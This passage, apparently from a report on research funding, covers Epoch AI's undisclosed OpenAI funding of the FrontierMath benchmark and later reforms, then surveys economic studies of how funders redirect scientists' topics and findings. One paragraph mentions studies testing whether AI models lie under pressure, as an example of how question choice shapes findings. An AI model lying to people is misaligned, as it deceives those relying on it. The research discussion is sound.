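One contributor had guessed from the start that an AI company, probably OpenAI, was funding the project. The mathematician thought the project had a worse ratio of safety benefit to possible AI acceleration than their other research, and drafted an email to withdraw. They never sent it, and wrote in the discussion of *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* that staying had been the right decision because they had learned from working on something with a direct impact.

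When a reader urged Epoch to get OpenAI's promise in writing, another, more sceptical contributor replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring, because nobody could easily check whether OpenAI had kept it. Companies may also train on data without noticing.

Several people on LessWrong were sure that some mathematicians would have refused to take part if they had known about OpenAI's funding. This is quite likely in a group of more than 60, but those making the claim were mostly speaking for others, and nobody counted how many would have refused. Epoch said it was contacting the contributors individually, and could have asked them.

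The contractor also pointed out that many people will work for less at a nonprofit than on a project OpenAI has commissioned. If mathematicians would charge a nonprofit $1,000 per problem but a company $1,500, the company saves $150,000 on 300 problems by paying through the nonprofit. Mathematicians might mind this even if they have no objection to OpenAI.

One commenter explained how access might help OpenAI but still considered FrontierMath good overall, because the world would be better informed about AI's progress. Others replied that misleading people was wrong whether or not it sped up AI. The damage to trust lasted for some time. *Thinking Machines* (2025), an academic survey of AI and mathematics, described o3's result as "somewhat controversial" because of OpenAI's funding and access.

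### How Epoch handled its later problems

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they agreed to take part, and to disclose sponsors publicly. Its first chance to keep this promise was Tier 4, a harder set of problems that OpenAI also funded. About 30 mathematicians met in Berkeley in May 2025 to finish it. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, they could discuss the problems only on the messaging app Signal, and earned $7,500 for each one that OpenAI's o4-mini model failed to solve.

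Epoch AI named OpenAI as the funder on the meeting's website and said that OpenAI had access to the problems for evaluations, except for a held-out set. Mathematicians could read this before they applied, which was an improvement, although Epoch did not say on the website who would own the problems.

Epoch has also shown that it can test a company's system without handing over the problems. For *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a paper on a Google system, Epoch's staff entered the Tier 4 problems themselves, and the developers never saw them. The system solved 48% of them in May 2026, a record at the time, so a company could do well without OpenAI's privileged access.

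However, keeping problems secret can make errors harder to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected or removed 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026 because of errors. If more mathematicians had been free to read the problems, they might have found some of these errors sooner.

Epoch made larger changes in 2026 with Open Problems, a collection of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch alone owns the collection. The questions are public, and Epoch sells access to the programs that check proposed answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which announced the first version, promised that this access would be offered on equal terms and never exclusively. Schmidt Sciences, rather than an AI company, paid for that version.

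The contributors also have more rights. They can keep working on the problems they submit. If a buyer's AI system finds an answer to one, the buyer must tell both Epoch and the contributor, and all three have joint rights to publish it.

OpenAI was still the only buyer when Epoch AI updated the project's page in September 2026. Any company may buy access, but for now only OpenAI can check answers whenever it wants, and Epoch depends on it for this income. Epoch would be more independent if several companies paid, or if a foundation covered the cost and Epoch gave the programs away.

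Epoch went further that month with a set of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It published the whole list and the code for running the test, so no company has privileged access. But Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) does not say who paid for the project, which used more than $220,000 of computing. Epoch may have had no sponsor, but it could have said so.

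### What to ask before taking part

An academic who receives an invitation like Epoch's needs to know five things. A truthful but vague answer can be nearly as misleading as none:

| Subject | Vague answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | An AI company is paying | The company's name, and who else is paying |
| Owner | We run the test | Who owns the problems and can decide what happens to them later |
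| Access | We keep the problems confidential | Who receives the questions, who receives the solutions, and when |
| Intended use | Evaluation | Whether the funder may use the problems to train, compare or select unfinished models |
| Right to speak | You must sign a confidentiality agreement | What contributors may say about the funder and the terms, and from what date |

Most of the mathematicians did not know about OpenAI's involvement. According to The Decoder, their confidentiality agreements covered only the problems, so those who did know were apparently free to talk about it.

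An organisation may be unable to answer some questions because it has already signed a contract with the funder. One reader suggested that it should then answer "yes", "no" or "can't reply", so that a mathematician who hears "can't reply" at least knows there is something to worry about. Settling the matter before signing would be better. Epoch could have told OpenAI that it wouldn't recruit anyone without naming the company, and OpenAI could then have agreed or found someone else to collect the problems.

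Contributors should also ask for the promises in writing. As the sceptical contributor said, a written ban on training would be hard to enforce. But another commenter pointed out that a company takes a greater legal risk by breaking a written promise than a verbal one, especially if an employee later reveals what happened.

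## What larger studies show about funders and research agendas

One of Epoch's contractors argued that many people will work for less at a nonprofit than for an AI company. Economists have studied a similar trade-off, in which scientists accept lower pay so they can choose what they work on. Other economists have used data on thousands of scientists to estimate how far money can change what they study.

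### The price of directing research

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) compares research at universities with research at companies. A university promises scientists that they can choose their own projects, but a company can't credibly promise this because, once they are hired, its owner will want them to work on whatever is most profitable.

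In their model, a scientist can take a "practical" approach to a problem, which might solve it, or an "alternative" approach, which can't. Scientists only find out which one they prefer after they have started to think about the problem. The model has five variables:

- *R* is the salary that the scientist could earn in another profession.
- *α* is the probability that the scientist will prefer the practical approach.
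- *z* is the extra pay that would make up for having to take the less appealing approach.
- *p* is the probability that the practical approach works.
- *V* is the value of a solution.

A university pays *R* and lets the scientist choose the approach, so its expected gain is *αpV* − *R*. A company always insists on the practical approach. Scientists know they will dislike this with probability 1 − *α*, so they demand a salary of *R* + (1 − *α*)*z*, and the company's expected gain is *pV* − *R* − (1 − *α*)*z*.

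The second gain minus the first is (1 − *α*)(*pV* − *z*), so direction is worth its price when *pV* is greater than *z*. The probability *α* doesn't affect this condition, because if scientists are more likely to work on something else, the value and the price of direction rise in the same proportion.

For example, let *R* be $60,000, *α* 80%, *z* $100,000 and *p* 10%. The university then pays $60,000 and the company $80,000:

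| Value of a solution | Expected value with direction (*pV*) | Net gain if scientists choose | Net gain with direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900,000 | $90,000 | $12,000 | $10,000 |
| $1 million | $100,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| $2 million | $200,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 |

Most inventions take several stages, and success at an early stage is worth much less because the later ones may fail. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that will be worth $10 billion if all ten stages of development succeed. At the last stage, salaries hardly matter, and the company wants every scientist on the task. If the chance of getting through the last nine stages is only one in a thousand, success at the first is worth about $10 million, and cheaper scientists who sometimes work on other things may be the better choice. The best plan in the model is always to start in a university and move to a company later,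 if at all.

Moving research from universities to a company too early can make success less likely. In one of their numerical examples, a product needs eight stages, and leaving the first three to universities is best, which gives the product a 7.8% chance of reaching the market. If a company takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, because the company can only justify hiring about two scientists for the second stage. The example exaggerates the difference by assuming that academics cost nothing, so a university can employ as many as it likes.

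Scientists who depart from the agenda may also find something better. If the alternative approach has a 1% chance of opening up new research worth $5 million, that chance is worth $50,000. In the table's example, directing the research would then be worthwhile only if *pV* were above $150,000, instead of $100,000. The chapter that grew into Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a valuable detour of this kind.

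A funder can also offer academics a small incentive without giving them orders. Suppose half of the reluctant scientists in the example would take the practical approach for $10,000, and the other half for $190,000. A $10,000 prize would then raise the probability that a scientist takes this approach from 80% to 90%. It would add only $1,000 to the average cost of a scientist, because most of the prize money could replace salary. If a solution is worth $2 million, the expected gain would be $119,000, almost as much as with full direction. Funding calls on a broad topic probably work similarly, attracting academics who don't mind a small change and leaving the others alone.

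### Applying the model to long-term risk

Aghion and colleagues wrote about companies that sell products, so applying their model to organisations that work on long-term risk is an extrapolation. Unlike a company, which eventually learns how much a drug earns, a foundation may never learn whether it prevented a catastrophe. If the foundation believes human extinction is at stake, it may value success so highly that *pV* exceeds any salary. Under the model, direction would then almost always be the better choice.

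But the model assumes that the manager knows which approach is practical. In the example, academics choose the right approach 80% of the time. If a foundation's staff chose it only 70% of the time, directing the academics would lower the chance of success even if directing them cost nothing. MIRI's leaders and most of Open Philanthropy's advisers disagreed about which approach was right, since the advisers doubted that MIRI's mathematical problems were the crucial ones.

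Mission-driven organisations can also hire people who already want to work on their problem. For them *α* is close to 100%, so the organisation needs to pay little or nothing extra to have them focus on it. This may be why MIRI could do very early-stage research outside a university, where the model would normally put it. This works only while there are enough such people to hire. To grow further, an organisation has to persuade others and offer them the extra pay in the model.

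### How much scientists pay for freedom

The model depends on scientists accepting lower salaries for more freedom. Averages can hide this trade-off because the best scientists may get both high pay and freedom. For instance, a company that forbids publishing might offer a strong candidate $120,000 and one that allows it might offer $90,000, while a weaker candidate's only offer is $50,000 from a company that forbids it. The jobs that allow publishing then pay more on average ($90,000 compared with $85,000), although the strong candidate would give up $30,000 by taking one.

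*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person, using postdoctoral biologists who had each received several. Differences in ability between people therefore could not distort the result. In the working paper, Stern found that companies that let their staff publish paid 25% less on average. The pattern also held when he left out offers from universities.

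A biologist may be free to publish results on a topic that the company chose, so the 25% isn't a direct estimate of what scientists would pay to choose their own topic. The figure may be more relevant to an organisation that wants secrecy. When MIRI stopped publishing most of its research, it was asking new recruits to give up a freedom that the biologists had valued at a quarter of their pay.

The figure could also be too low. Companies may profit from letting their scientists publish, and pass on some of that profit in salaries. If the biologists valued publishing at 35% of their salary and companies passed on gains worth 10%, Stern would see a gap of 25%. Aghion and colleagues add that people who would never leave a university don't apply to companies, so their much stronger preference for freedom would not appear in his data.

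His method also assumes that the offers were equally serious and that the employers had the same opinion of the candidate. If a company that allowed publishing offered someone less because it was less keen on them, the lower offer would look like the price of being free to publish. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, notes that Stern tried to collect offers from the final round of hiring, which makes this problem less likely.

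### The cost of a new topic

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers gives the most direct estimate of what it costs to redirect scientists. He studied targeted calls by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Scientists can normally propose almost any project to the NIH, but a targeted call sets money aside for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. The calls he studied each offered roughly $2–3 million.

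Myers looked at more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a funding call they could have entered. About one in 1,800 led to an application. He used software to compare the text of each call with the scientist's earlier papers, giving more weight to rare topics that appeared in both. For example, two papers that both mention an unusual virus count as more similar than two that both mention cells.

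He then estimated how much more likely scientists were to apply when a call offered more money, and when its topic was closer to their earlier work. He used these two effects to calculate how much extra money would make up for a less familiar topic. He also had to allow for competition, because a larger fund attracts more rivals, which discourages some scientists from applying. A simple comparison would therefore make scientists seem less interested in money than they are.

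Familiarity with a topic influenced scientists' choice of projects much more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a funding call had about 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile. Scientists would need to expect four times as much funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their earlier work. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an early version of the study's abstract, which put the extra funding needed at $1 million a year.

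One standard deviation is a small change. Myers gives the example of virologists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A similar test of a dengue vaccine would be an unusually close next project. A vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be a project of average closeness, and the virologists would need the fourfold increase to be indifferent between the two.

*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), an article for a wider audience, estimated that scientists would need to expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%. That figure accounts for the chance of winning, so a scientist with a one-in-four chance would need the grant to be $16 million. None of the NIH's common grants is anywhere near that large.

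Going by these figures, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Alignment Project should have trouble drawing researchers far from their current topics, since few of their grants exceed $1 million. Yet the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications. Many applicants may already have been working on something close, as several of the cooperative AI grantees were. Changing topic is also probably cheaper in computer science or economics than in biology. A biologist may need new equipment, and single pieces often cost more than $100,000. An economist who starts to study AI systems can keep the same methods and computer.

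Myers's estimate may be too high for AI safety for another reason. NIH staff told him that they used targeted calls to fill gaps where the agency had no active grants. If scientists had avoided these areas because they were dull or difficult, part of the extra money compensated them for that rather than for changing topic. AI safety was unattractive to most academics ten years ago but is now much more fashionable, so funders may have to pay less to attract them.

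Winning a targeted grant changed what scientists published. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. It is less clear how long these effects lasted. In 2019 Myers wrote that both faded after four to five years, which suggested that a lasting change would need much more money. In his 2024 lecture slides, he says without qualification that the changes persist. Both statements could be true if he counts five years as persistent, but a foundation that wants to build a permanent field would need to know whether the effects were still there after ten years.

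Myers found that the scientists who pursued these grants seemed to be more productive, and that this might more than make up for the extra cost of targeted calls. He was also surprised that hardly any large funder pays scientists to change direction without requiring them to promise new results at the same time. A foundation could instead pay for a year of retraining, as MIRI did on a small scale for people moving into machine learning.

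### Why researchers stay in their field

Academics have good reason to be cautious about changing topic. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025) measured how far researchers had moved from their previous work across millions of papers and patents. The further they moved, the less impact the new work had, and this penalty has grown over the past five decades. Papers that involved a larger change were also less likely to get published.

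A funder may still want a researcher to change topic. A professor's first paper on engineered pandemics could be more useful than another paper on a crowded subject, even if it has half the impact of her usual work. But the lower impact counts against her when she applies for her next job, unless the hiring committee cares about pandemics too. The comparison also doesn't prove that changing topic caused the whole drop in impact, since researchers may be more likely to switch when their work is already going badly.

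Economic theory also gives funders a reason to support topics that nobody yet rewards. In Daron Acemoglu's 2011 model, which Myers explains in his lecture, people can sell one technology today, and another may become useful later. A scientist who improves the second technology profits only if demand shifts to it before another scientist overtakes the improvement, but society benefits whoever gets the credit.

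If there is a 20% chance that demand will shift and a 60% chance that a rival will overtake the scientist first, the scientist has only an 8% chance of a later reward. Society has at least a 20% chance of benefiting, because the rival can build on the scientist's earlier work. Scientists will therefore spend too little time on the second technology, especially in competitive fields. Research on AI safety before about 2015 looks like a reasonable example, although the model can't show that this topic deserved the money.

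Myers points out that high switching costs partly correct this problem, because scientists who can't easily leave an unpopular field will still be there if it becomes important. Robock and Toon had worked on nuclear winter on and off since the 1980s, and without people like them Open Philanthropy would have had to pay newcomers to learn the subject.

### Longer grants

A funder can also change what scientists study by giving them more time. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, supports scientists for years, gives them a lot of freedom and tolerates early failure. The NIH reviews its grantees more often, asks them to promise particular results and is less forgiving at renewal.

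The study covered 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and tracked their work until 2006, according to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Make better science less limits longer time* (2009). Comparing them with ordinary NIH grantees would have been unfair because they were already highly regarded, so the economists gave more weight to NIH scientists with similar careers. They then compared how much each group changed. If the HHMI scientists went from two very influential papers to five, and similar NIH scientists went from two to three, the estimated effect would be two papers.

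Azoulay and colleagues found that the HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group, and changed direction in ways that suggested they were exploring new lines of research. The HHMI scientists could choose their own topics, unlike the grantees in Myers's study, who had moved towards a topic that the NIH chose.

This supports Sandberg's view, based on FHI's experience with short-term funding, that researchers need years of stability to work on unusual questions. But the study can't isolate the effect of grant length, because HHMI also offered money, prestige and freedom. A one-year grant with complete freedom might have some of the same benefits. HHMI may also have noticed signs of promise that didn't appear in publication records, in which case the scientists it chose would have done better than the comparison group anyway.

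The scientists in the study were also already successful, so a foundation that gives the same freedom to untested researchers may get many more failures. FHI's short contracts limited that risk but gave its staff less security than HHMI's scientists had.

### Questions and answers

None of these studies tested whether funders changed the answers scientists reached. The best evidence on that comes from medicine, where many trials address similar questions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for the health research network Cochrane, examined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely to have favourable results on effectiveness and 34% more likely to have favourable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies had favourable results, about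 64 of every 100 company-funded studies would.

The sponsored studies did not look worse by the usual standards for judging trials, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The bias may therefore come from decisions those standards don't cover. A company might test its new painkiller against too low a dose of an old one, or leave an unfavourable trial unpublished. It might also sponsor trials mainly of drugs it has good reason to think will work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias.

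The choice of question can therefore affect the findings even when everyone reports them honestly. The doctor who compares a painkiller with a weak dose of another correctly finds that the first works better. Similarly, a foundation that pays only for tests of whether AI models lie under pressure will receive more reports of lying than one that pays for studies of everyday use. Each report may be accurate, but a minister who reads only the reports on models under pressure will get a misleading impression of how often models lie.

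The 27% figure may not apply to philanthropies. A drug company loses sales if its product fails a trial. A foundation has no product to sell and could spend its money elsewhere if it learned that a danger was small, as Open Philanthropy might have done with nuclear winter. But a foundation's staff may have spent years on a danger and told donors that it is serious, so they have careers and reputations to protect. The effect could therefore be smaller or larger than in medicine. Measuring it would require many studies of the same question with different kinds of funders, and few such groups of studies exist for long-term risks.

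Private groups can also influence research questions through the government. Myers describes a 2015 study in which Hegde and Sampat found that diseases mentioned by the US Congress often became the subject of targeted NIH grants. Lobbying by patients' groups was an important reason Congress mentioned these diseases. NIH staff told Myers that members of Congress often followed up their formal requests with phone calls or visits.

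This influence was not necessarily harmful, because the lobbying tended to favour diseases that caused more suffering and offered better scientific opportunities. The NIH also rarely wrote a funding call about a single topic. When Congress asked for Zika research after the 2016 outbreak, for example, the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call on dangerous infections. An organisation worried about engineered pandemics could lobby in the same way, but much of the money would go to other diseases.

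### Company money and AI research

Technology companies fund a large part of academic AI research. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) looked up the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla compared these companies with the tobacco industry, which funded academics to look responsible, influence universities, steer research questions and find scientists who would take its side.

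The comparison between technology and tobacco companies has weaknesses. Tobacco companies were trying to cast doubt on one well-supported finding, that smoking kills. A technology company may fund a professor because it wants better speech recognition or hopes to hire her students, neither of which requires her to deny anything. Its products also have many more benefits than cigarettes. Counting professors who have taken company money doesn't show what they would have studied or concluded without it.

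The count is still useful as a measure of dependence. If a university wants a committee to judge whether an AI company's product is dangerous, it may struggle to find experts without ties to the industry. These ties matter even if the professors are honest, because they may never have had a reason to study the harms. A fairer test of the tobacco comparison would check whether professors wrote less about such harms after they received company money, compared with similar colleagues who received none.

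Research on AI safety is broader than the concerns of its largest philanthropic funders. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed papers and found a great deal of work on practical problems with current systems, including research on understanding how models work and making them harder to fool. They worried that treating AI safety as a branch of existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons.

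If many academics already study related problems, funders may not need them to change topics much. Someone who tests whether a sticker on a road sign can fool a self-driving car's software could test whether a strange request can fool a chatbot. In Myers's terms, this might be a small step that costs funders fairly little. However, AI safety organisations often publish on their own websites and forums, so a review of mainly peer-reviewed papers will tend to miss the work closest to those organisations' concerns. Neither the review nor Ahmed and colleagues' description of the AI safety community can show why researchers chose their topics.

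Funders could measure this by adapting Myers's method. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, knows who applied to the Alignment Project and which 41 shortlisted proposals it turned down. It could compare the applicants' earlier papers with the text of the call, then follow the 60 successful teams and the 41 rejected ones for ten years. The two groups would need similar scores, or the winners might differ because they were better to begin with. With only about 100 teams, the study would also miss small effects.

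Software that compares texts might also be easy to fool. A computer scientist can add the word "alignment" to a paper about ordinary software testing, and the paper will seem closer to the call for proposals. Specialists could read a sample of papers from before and after the grants, without knowing who received the money, and judge whether the research had changed or only the vocabulary.
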